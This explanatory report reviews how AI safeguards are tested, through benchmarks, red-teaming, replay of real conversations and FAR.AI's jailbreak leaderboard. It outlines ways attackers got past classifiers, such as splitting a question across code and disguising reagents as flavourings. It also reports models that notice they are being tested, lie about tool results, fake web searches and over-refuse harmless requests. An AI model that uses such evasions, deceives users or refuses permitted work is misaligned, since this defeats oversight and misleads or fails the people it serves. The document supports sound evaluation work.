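# How far AI safety techniques have been tested under deployment conditions

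## What counts as testing under deployment conditions

AI safety techniques, or safeguards, are methods that developers apply to an AI model, or to the system around it, to prevent harmful behaviour. Two are common in chatbots and other products built on large language models. Refusal training makes the model decline harmful requests or answer them safely. Classifiers are separate detectors that flag harmful requests and harmful answers. Developers test both before release, mostly with prepared prompts and people asked to attack the system. Deployment conditions are those of real use, with real users, determined attackers, the complete product, long conversations and change over time. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, found important gaps in the evidence on how safeguards perform under these conditions. It attributes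 the gaps partly to the pace of development, which leaves little time to evaluate a safeguard under realistic conditions.

### How the safeguards work

Refusal training happens before release. In a common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like those rated highly. When a request is harmful, raters favour a refusal or a safe answer. Developers often add adversarial training, in which they write attacks that draw harmful answers from the model, then train it to refuse them. Many of these attacks are jailbreaks, which word or arrange a request so that the model gives an answer its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons. Refusal training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, rather than adding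 a separate component to the product, so the developer has to train the model again to change its effect.

An input classifier scores the request before the model answers. An output classifier scores the answer, often while the model is still producing it, and can cut it off midway. The developer sets the score above which the system blocks, and a lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes two variants. An exchange classifier scores the answer together with the request that led to it. A probe is a very small detector that uses the main model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation.

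A finished product combines the user's message with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the earlier turns of the conversation and anything it has stored about the user. The input classifier scores this combined text. If the text passes, the model answers or declines according to its training, and the output classifier scores the response. A harmful answer reaches the user only when every layer fails, but the layers may not fail independently. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attackers designed one attack to break each layer in turn.

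### Five parts of deployment conditions

Most requests to a general chatbot are harmless, while a test set may be half harmful. This difference matters because even a small error rate on harmless requests can make a safeguard unusable when there are many of them. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes MCP-Guard, a published defence whose developers tested it on a balanced sample of 5,258 items from a generated benchmark. MCP-Guard's neural detector reached 96.01% accuracy. A detector that erred on 4% of harmless requests would wrongly flag 40,000 of every million.

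Attackers who meet a refusal often reword the request and try again. An attack revised in response to the particular safeguard it faces is called an adaptive attack. Cunningham and colleagues give examples from tests of an earlier system with separate input and output classifiers. Attackers got a forbidden question past the input classifier by scattering it across the functions of a computer program and telling the model to reassemble it. They also had the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, so that the answer looked innocent to the output classifier, which was not given the request. Simply trying more times also helps. Using figures that developers reported for models released between April 2024 and July 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time at prompt injection, in which specially written input circumvents a model's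 safeguards.

The complete product includes the system prompt, memory and tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run commands. Tools let a model take actions, which can fail in ways that their descriptions do not reveal. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run computer networks, describes a proposed repair that looks safe as text but fails because of access policies or dependencies between systems. A test of the model alone would miss this failure because it would check only the text.

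Long conversations pose a different difficulty because the risk of a message can depend on the messages before it. A question about a colleague's working hours is harmless alone but alarming after forty messages about a grudge, and a safeguard that scores each message separately cannot detect the difference. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that static benchmarks miss such harms altogether, because the harms emerge from sustained exchange between a person and a model.

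Change over time includes both new attacks and new ideas of what counts as harmful. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows a classifier that the Chinese security company Sangfor put into production on 30 March 2026. By June the company had to add 15 new kinds of threat to the classifier's training. The March version scored 93.72 out of 100 on S-Eval, a public safety benchmark, but 52.42 on requests for help with gambling and 21.56 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty. The researchers chose these threats because the classifier had let them through, so low scores were to be expected. Still, none of the eight openly available classifiers they tried scored above 28 on the sovereignty material. The paper is the company's own account and covers only single requests and single exchanges.

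### Six kinds of test

A static benchmark applies the same prompts and scoring rule to every model and safeguard. The result is often an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful output. Benchmarks are easy to run and repeat, but no attacker adapts to the safeguard during the test. A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently than it would with a user.

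In red-teaming, people or programs try to defeat a safeguard so that its developer learns where it fails. This tests the safeguard against attackers who adapt to it. It doesn't show how the safeguard handles the ordinary mix of requests, since every participant is an attacker, and it tests the complete product only if the attackers have access to the product rather than the model alone.

In a replay test, a developer gives an unreleased model the openings of real past conversations and studies how it continues them. The requests and their context are real, but the users were talking to an older model and cannot react to the new one. The developer also needs a substitute for any tools, because the files and websites from the original conversations may be gone.

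In shadow deployment, the developer runs a safeguard on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. Anthropic did this with a set of classifiers for a month from 1 December 2025. The traffic is current and comes through the real product, but the new safeguard doesn't affect attackers, so they have no reason to work around it.

In active use with measurement, the safeguard is in force while the developer counts what it does. All five parts of deployment conditions are present, but the count misses harmful requests that nothing flagged. An incident record collects failures found by users, journalists or the developer. These are real failures of complete products, but the record does not include the total number of uses, so a rising number of reports may reflect more failures, more users or better detection.

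| Kind of test | Real mix of requests | Adapting attackers | Complete product | Long conversations | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark | no | no | rarely | rarely | no |
| Red-teaming | no | yes | if attackers get it | in attacks only | only if repeated |
| Replay test | yes, as recorded | no | partly | up to the new answer | no |
| Shadow deployment | yes | no | yes | if the safeguard scores whole conversations | during the trial |
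| Active use with measurement | yes | yes | yes | yes | while measurement lasts |
| Incident record | reported failures only | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The network-operations survey proposes a similar ladder, from static questions through a live testbed to "canary" use, in which a system does a limited amount of real work that operators can undo. Formal readiness scales similarly grade how far a technology has been proven. However, *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) notes that live evaluation gives up the controlled conditions that make benchmarks safe to run and comparable across systems and years. It suggests keeping a stable set of tasks alongside a live one. A safeguard's good record in one company's live traffic may therefore be hard to compare with the record of a competitor's safeguard.

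### NIST's ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to combine several kinds of test on the same systems in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The draft *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) describes three levels of testing. Model testing uses a short script of prompts to confirm that an application does what its developer claims. In red-teaming, people attack the application's guardrails, the rules about what it may and may not tell a user. In field testing, people use the application for an ordinary task and then fill in a questionnaire.

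In its ARIA pilot, NIST replaced dangerous subjects with harmless ones. An application that discusses a television series without revealing later episodes stood in for one that must guard dangerous knowledge, for example about biological materials. NIST used a meal planner to test whether applications respect individual needs such as allergies, and a travel planner to test whether they state falsehoods confidently. Five organisations took part, with seven applications, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The public red-teaming event enrolled 457 people, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025).

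The published example scores are based on data from fewer people. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) uses questionnaires from 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers, and expert annotations of 196 sessions. It scores the answers from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning greater risk. The main score measures whether the application did its job validly and reliably, which includes keeping to its guardrails. The table gives this score for three applications, with the annotators' separate score for guardrail violations in brackets. Both scores come from the appendices that NIST (2025) published with the report.

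| Testing level | Travel planner | TV series | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 (3.00) | 2.29 (5.00) | 6.30 (5.33) |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 (3.87) | 3.55 (5.40) | 3.39 (4.24) |
| Field testing | 2.36 (3.42) | 4.29 (3.26) | 2.80 (2.50) |

The travel planner scored worst in red-teaming, the television application in ordinary use, and the meal planner on its script. For guardrail violations alone, scores were lower in ordinary use than in red-teaming for all three, as one would expect when people are not trying to break anything. But the meal planner's script had only eight prompts and the television application's only three, and the scores have no estimate of uncertainty. Greenberg and colleagues warn against ranking the models on these scores. They offer several explanations for the meal planner's poor result on the script, and the pilot's data are not enough to tell which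 is right. Among them are that field testers overlooked faults that annotators caught and that the scripted prompts did not resemble real use.

Even ARIA's field testing covers only some of the five parts. It included whole applications, ordinary people and conversations of several turns. However, the testers worked on assigned tasks, so NIST determined the mix of requests, and the plan left the study of users over longer periods to future evaluations. Schwartz and colleagues call these "quasi-real world conditions". The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* described an ARIA-linked red-teaming exercise in October 2024 that found 139 new ways to break AI systems but whose results had not been published.

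### Stopping harm and sparing legitimate users

NIST counts a guardrail violation both when an application releases prohibited content and when it withholds permitted content. In the set of judgements that NIST lists as calibrated, annotators found a violation in 49 of 267 cases, but the total does not separate the two kinds. Anyone choosing a safeguard has to judge separately whether it stops harm and how much it hinders legitimate users. These results differed widely for the television application. Field testers gave it the best possible score, 0.0, for not revealing spoilers, but a middling 5.00 for each of unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction.

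A single overall score can hide over-refusal, the refusal or blocking of legitimate requests. Sangfor's March classifier caught 97.38% of harmful requests phrased as role-play but also blocked 66.87% of the harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of blocked requests that were harmful, was still about 84. These figures imply that roughly two thirds of the test requests were harmful. If only 1% of role-play requests were harmful, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 3.

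Refusal training produces the same spread. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three of Anthropic's Claude models refused to engage with biological sequences:

| Model | Refused, toxins | Refused, harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused slightly more of the toxins than Opus 4.8, but it also refused nearly six times as much harmless work. A refusal does not prove that the model recognised a toxin, since it may be declining the whole subject.

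Live traffic gives a fairly good indication of how often a classifier wrongly flags harmless requests. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the classifier marks as harmful, correctly or not. If it flags 5 requests in 10,000, it cannot have wrongly flagged more than 5 in 10,000, and the developer can know this without reading any conversations. Many developers do not publish their flag rate. The Model Context Protocol audit compared six defences against prompt injection, and only three came with a usable false-positive rate.

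The share of harmful requests that a safeguard stops is hard to measure in live traffic, because a developer would have to find the requests that the safeguard failed to distinguish from ordinary ones. Cunningham and colleagues therefore measured their refusal rate on live traffic but relied on red-teaming for evidence of robustness. Vaccaro and colleagues object that red-teaming usually ends when the model produces harmful text, without testing whether anyone could do harm with it. They propose measuring uplift, *U* = *H*<sub>AI</sub> / *H*, where *H*<sub>AI</sub> is how well people perform a harmful task, or a safe substitute for it, with the model's help and *H* is how well they perform it with ordinary tools such as web search. A value of 1 means that the model added nothing. Comparing *U* with a safeguard switched on and off would come close to measuring the harm the safeguard prevents,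 but the uplift studies that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed had samples that were too small, lacked control groups or used methods too different to compare.

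## Benchmarks and staged attacks

A static safety benchmark consists of a list of prompts, a way of marking each answer and a rule for combining the marks into a score. A tester sends every prompt to the model, has a person or a second model mark the answers, and reports the share that pass or fail. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes 500 published adversarial prompts about national security and public safety, written by experts, each with its own marking scheme of four to seven questions.

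A benchmark score describes only how one model in one configuration answered one list of prompts. Treating it as evidence about real use means assuming that the prompts resemble what users send, that the grades correspond to actual harm, that the tester used the finished product's safeguards, and that users give up after a refusal.

### What the prompts cover

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) test only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new examples of a known kind of failure, for instance by generating variations on an attack. Five cover problems that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety researchers rarely test, such as the loss of accuracy when inputs differ from the training data. Only two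 look for behaviour that nobody had predicted. A good score therefore mostly reflects how well a developer has handled problems researchers had already described. Only 72 of the benchmarks come with a statement of the risks they leave out, so readers often cannot tell how much a score covers.

Published prompts also become less useful as tests over time. A developer can train a model on them deliberately, or accidentally because training data includes much of the public web. Developers also patch widely shared jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected published jailbreaks to work poorly for this reason, so they mostly adapted the underlying techniques rather than copying the prompts. A benchmark that reuses the published wording may make a safeguard look strong when a reworded version of the same attack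 would get through.

### How a score counts harm

Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks, or 79%, rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, so an insult and a usable weapon recipe each count as one failure. Thirty-six benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Even if GPT-2, a model from 2019, and GPT-5 failed equally often, GPT-5's failures could do far more damage, because GPT-2 was not capable of producing a weapon design at all. Harm can therefore rise even when the failure rate falls from one generation of models to the next.

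A benchmark also gives its categories whatever weight its developers chose, while some kinds of request are much more common than others. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, and take the prevalences from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of a benchmark's self-harm requests, and such requests made up 5 in every 10,000 real ones. Multiplying the unrefused share, 0.022, by 0.0005 gives about 11 unrefused self-harm requests per million. For hate and toxicity, the refusal rate was 95.1% and the prevalence was 14 in 10,000, which gives about 69 per million. This estimate is about six times the one for self-harm, although the refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points.

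The correction assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts in the same category, and this is the assumption that most needs checking. It also counts every answer other than a refusal as a failure. Because requests for help with biological weapons are so rare, the correction would give them almost no weight, even though one successful request might do more harm than all the other failures in the table. Yu and colleagues recommend combining likelihood with severity for this reason.

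### Marking and configuration

Safety benchmarks depend on people's judgements about which answers are harmful, and qualified people disagree. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One had worked on mental health and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm consistently. He ran training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of annotation to bring their judgements closer together. Another developer considered safety subjective and thought people could reasonably differ about it. If she is right, training annotators until they agree makes scores more consistent but discards real differences among the people who will use the product.

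Most large benchmarks use a second model to grade responses, which adds errors of its own. In its guide *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. The company concedes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company recommends checking AI graders against human experts and reporting statistical uncertainty. It also warns that small choices can change results, such as whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended and the order of the options.

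The tested configuration can also differ from the product. Ryan notes that testers run some evaluations with the standard safeguards disabled, to measure the model's behaviour without them. The results help a developer decide which safeguards to add, but don't measure how well those safeguards work. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results gain sources of variation each time a test widens, from a model to a system to several interacting agents. A test of the model alone is more repeatable than a test of the complete product, partly because it leaves out much of what happens in use.

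Single-prompt tests also miss gradual escalation. According to Anthropic's guide, a model that answers the first message well may fail by the fifth. Models may also be growing more aware that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

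### Refusal as a measure of safety

Many benchmarks count refusals because they are easy to recognise. Anthropic notes in its guide that a model that refused every message about suicide would score well on this measure but leave a person in crisis without support or a referral to human help. The company argues that in biology and cybersecurity, a good answer usually engages with a legitimate request but withholds the operational details that could enable harm. It recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

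Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) did this for 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. They collected more than 7.1 million answers to prompts from four benchmarks and had two other models classify each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer. The table shows this rate and the over-refusal rate for five of the models on OR-Bench, a benchmark built around harmless requests that look dangerous.

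| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Airavata refused two fifths of the harmless requests and still complied with more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen did well on both, so a model can resist harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones. Across all 21 models the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about its vulnerability. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because with only 21 models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, which is consistent with a moderate relationship in either direction. The differences between individual models in the table are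 better evidence than the correlation.

Results also varied between groups in ways the averages don't show. Airavata complied with 8.99% of the prompts attacking people with mental disabilities, the highest harmful compliance rate for any group in any of the models. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Its predecessor refused to respond to a user who wrote only that they were proud of being Jewish.

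These numbers depend on which model judges the responses. The two judging models largely agreed on over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance. The table uses the verdicts of a Llama model, and one of the models it judged is also from the Llama family. The audit also covers mostly small models, tested without the classifiers that commercial chatbots use. It is good evidence that refusal rates are a poor measure of safety, but it only weakly supports conclusions about products people use today.

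### What companies use instead

Benchmark developers often do not know whether anyone uses their benchmarks. One of Li and colleagues' interviewees had published a benchmark on a popular sharing site and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether any company had adopted it. The interviewees in industry did not use published benchmarks to inform decisions about their own products. They described internal evaluations that draw on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback. One suspected that companies publicise benchmark results as public relations, and another worried that good scores give developers a false sense of safety.

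Li and colleagues interviewed five people, recruited through their own networks and social media, so the interviews cannot establish how common this is. The interviewees had worked on subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health rather than weapons or hacking. But their account fits what large developers describe publicly. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI combines automated tests with expert review and that Google combines them with human red-teaming. Companies that rely on logs and red-teaming may well have better evidence than the benchmarks provide, but outsiders can rarely inspect it.

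### The arithmetic of repeated tries

A benchmark usually reports how often a single attempt succeeds, whereas an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

| Chance per try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
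|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts thus has about a 63% chance of failing at least once against someone who makes a hundred independent attempts. Bengio and colleagues report that prompt injection succeeds about half the time within ten tries. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 6.7%, and at least one of a hundred tries would succeed 99.9% of the time.

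Real tries are not independent, however, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Suppose one harmful request in a hundred always gets past a safeguard and the other 99 never do. A benchmark would report a success rate of 1%, but an attacker who wanted one of the 99 would never succeed by repeating it. The same figure of one half after ten tries could come from a few models that almost always fail and a few that almost never do. Repeating a request may eventually work against a model, because its answers vary between attempts, but repetition helps less against a classifier, which normally gives identical text the same score.

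The success rate over many attempts rises if attackers learn from each refusal and falls if the developer closes their accounts. If an attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure carries a 5% chance that the developer closes the account, an attacker has only about a 17% chance of succeeding before losing the account, however many times they are willing to try. A new account gives them another 17% chance. Nobody can therefore calculate a safeguard's resistance to many attempts from its resistance to one, so a developer who wants to report both has to measure them separately.

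### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested commercial models from four companies against jailbreak attacks under the same conditions. They collected 67 known jailbreak techniques from research papers, code repositories and online communities, along with a few of their own. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500, for a total of 1,500 attacks per model.

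An attack counted as universal for a domain if it worked on more than 75% of that domain's 72 harmful requests. The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests were technical questions whose content is dangerous whatever the motive, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half were simpler and had an obvious harmful purpose. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on a small sample and used the full set only for attacks that did well.

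| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Total | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The cost is an estimate of what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's own tools, so it leaves out the work of building them. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a lower figure of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone. FAR.AI also claims there that the $58 attack drew harmful information across every domain. The full report supports only a weaker claim, because it counts an attack as universal if it passes in any one domain, and none of the expert's 500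 attacks was universal for biology on Grok 4.5.

The repeated-tries formula applies quite well to random draws because each draw is independent of the last. At 63 successes in 1,000, an attacker has an even chance of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 within 11 draws and a 95% chance within about 46. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same chances take about 38 and 165 draws. The experienced red-teamer's choices were universal 77% of the time on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 12 and 26 times the rate of random search. The red-teamer had not tailored the attacks to either model, so a specialist working on one of them could probably do better.

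Where 1,000 random draws produced no success, the true share of universal jailbreaks could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In a space of more than 100 million combinations, that would be about 300,000 attacks. The researchers likewise treat the result as a lower limit on cost.

Marking errors probably made the counts too low. The researchers compared their automated markers' labels with human labels on 600 answers. The markers wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to be scored at 75%. The misses were probably uneven, since the clearest harmful answers are the easiest to recognise. But some universal attacks may still have been left out of the counts, most likely in biology, where the markers missed 33% of real successes.

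All 360 of the leaderboard's requests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would have a perfect record, as it would on the refusal benchmarks. This affects the comparison because Claude Fable 5's safeguards were broad. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, acknowledges that the model's classifiers block some harmless uses out of caution, although fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. A full comparison of the four models would report both the number of successful attacks on each model and the number of legitimate requests it blocks.

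FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. A model meets the standard if attackers cannot reliably get usable help with the weapons and cyberattacks in the test through any known or easily discoverable combination of the 67 techniques. Timm and colleagues recommend meeting it with several independent defences, such as filters on inputs and outputs and monitors on the model's reasoning and internal activations. They caution that passing does not show that a model is secure, although failing shows that attackers can break it with methods its competitors already withstand. In its announcement, FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

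The results support the claim that better safeguards are feasible, because the two models without a universal jailbreak were sold to the public. They do not show how much the other two developers would have to spend on such safeguards, or how many legitimate requests they would block.

### Attackers who adapt

All 1,500 attacks were fixed before the test began. Some included a second message, but its wording did not depend on the model's answer. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which they call dynamic methods, saying they cost too much to run across so many attacks and requests. They add that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. An adaptive attacker would therefore be most likely to overturn the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

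A low attack success rate means more when the attackers adapt to the safeguard. A safeguard can score well against fixed attacks by detecting the particular techniques in the test. An adaptive attacker uses the safeguard's decisions to find what it fails to detect, so the developer cannot prepare by working from a list. Attackers did this to Anthropic's earlier input and output classifiers, finding requests and answers that looked harmless to each classifier on its own. Adding those attacks to a benchmark would test whether the developer had fixed that weakness, but the next attacker would look for a different one.

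The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested safeguards in this more demanding way, in cooperation with developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work, Davies reports a 100% success rate in jailbreaking frontier models, although he says attacks had become much harder. The models his team had tested most recently included ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, so his figure describes an earlier generation of models than the ones for which FAR.AI reports zeros. Davies also counts a jailbreak as successful if it lets a user carry out a harmful process over many exchanges with the model, while FAR.AI requires success on most of a list of separate requests. Because of these differences, the two results don't show that safeguards went from complete failure to complete security within a year.

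A success rate of 100% for every model also leaves no way to compare them. The effort needed for the first success, measured in expert hours or money, is more useful. FAR.AI's dollar figures allow this comparison for fixed attacks. A similar figure for adaptive attacks would require several teams of comparable skill to work on each model, and would depend on what they already knew about its safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The strength of that evidence depends on how long the testers tried and how skilled they were.

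Newer and more capable models are not necessarily harder to jailbreak. In a comparison Davies presents, capability scores account for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and he attributes the improvements to dedicated engineering. FAR.AI's tests of older models are consistent with this. Expert-guided attacks that were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but the newer model had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains. The preceding Claude and GPT models had none in any domain.

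### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are useful in large part because they cost little to run. Al Hasan and Biswas could not have employed people to attack 21 models in millions of conversations, but they could run existing prompts through all of them. A developer can run the same benchmark each time it changes a model and learn within hours whether something that used to work has stopped working. If a new team of red-teamers found more faults than the last team, the developer would not know whether the model had become worse or the team was better.

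Benchmarks also allow comparisons that developers do not make. FAR.AI points out in its announcement that companies usually compare a model with its own predecessor, which shows improvement but not whether a competitor's safeguards are better. One benchmark developer interviewed by Li and colleagues thought the main attraction of benchmarks was that outsiders can hold a company to a measure it did not design. In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, the standards group MLCommons proposes comparing models by their "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety score on ordinary prompts and its score under jailbreak attempts. The gap separates weakness under attack from poor behaviour in general, although a model that already does badly on ordinary prompts can have a small gap because its score has little room to fall.

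Automated tests can also predict the results of expert ones. Across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, FAR.AI's random attacks and its expert's attacks ranked the weak points almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert mostly improved on random search where it had already succeeded. Both sets of attacks used the same 67 techniques, so the agreement might not extend to an attacker who invents new ones. Within that limit, a developer could use a few thousand automated prompts to decide what its red-teamers should test first.

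## Replaying real conversations through unreleased models

Replay tests draw their prompts from past conversations rather than a fixed benchmark. OpenAI uses them to forecast how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur after a model's release. It introduced the method, called deployment simulation, on 16 June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report the experiments in full in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

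OpenAI had used real conversations in tests before. The safety reports it publishes with new models include results on Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts that drew bad answers from earlier models. Failure rates on them are therefore much higher than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the hate prompts, but graders found hateful content in about 0.04% of its answers to real users. In December 2025, Williams, Raymond and Carroll described a closer forerunner, production evaluations, on OpenAI's research blog. According to AI Productivity's *OpenAI Reveals How It Catches Coding Agents Misbehaving in Production*, these replaced the model's answer in a real ChatGPT conversation with one from a then-unreleased model, such as GPT-5 or GPT-5.1.

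### The five steps

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next answer, in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed.
4. Another model, the grader, marks each answer for each listed kind of misbehaviour, following fixed instructions. The share it marks is the forecast.
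5. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

They measure the error of a forecast as a factor:

error factor = the larger of (forecast ÷ actual rate) and (actual rate ÷ forecast)

If the actual rate is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error factor of 2.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. All were "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content the model should not produce, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and are the most relevant to refusal training. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

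OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it automatically removed identifying details. It left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts and traffic from other companies' software. People who want to hide what they are doing have good reason to use temporary chats or withhold permission, so the sample may include too few of them.

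### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

In the most widely quoted result, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts. These percentages come from only 13 cases, of which simulation got 12 right and Challenging Prompts 7. Each case is one kind of disallowed content at one change of model, and the 13 include only cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Without that condition there are 27 cases, of which simulation got 20 right (74%) and Challenging Prompts 16 (59%). The key points in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* include the 92% figure but not the condition.

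With 12 successes in 13 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to nearly 100%. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where every model had scored zero, so the prompts could not indicate a change in either direction.

A developer also cannot apply the condition before release, because it depends on how much the real rate will change. A condition on the size of the simulated change would be more useful. By the paper's rounded figures, the simulated rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and the predicted direction was right in 10 of those 12. A large simulated change therefore seems to be a fairly good sign of which way the real rate will move, although 12 cases is a small sample.

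### Predicting the rate itself

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 answers. "Lying about tools" means misstating or inventing what a tool returned. "Emotional reliance" means encouraging a harmful dependence on the chatbot. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
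|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. Its forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate would have been off by a factor of about 3.

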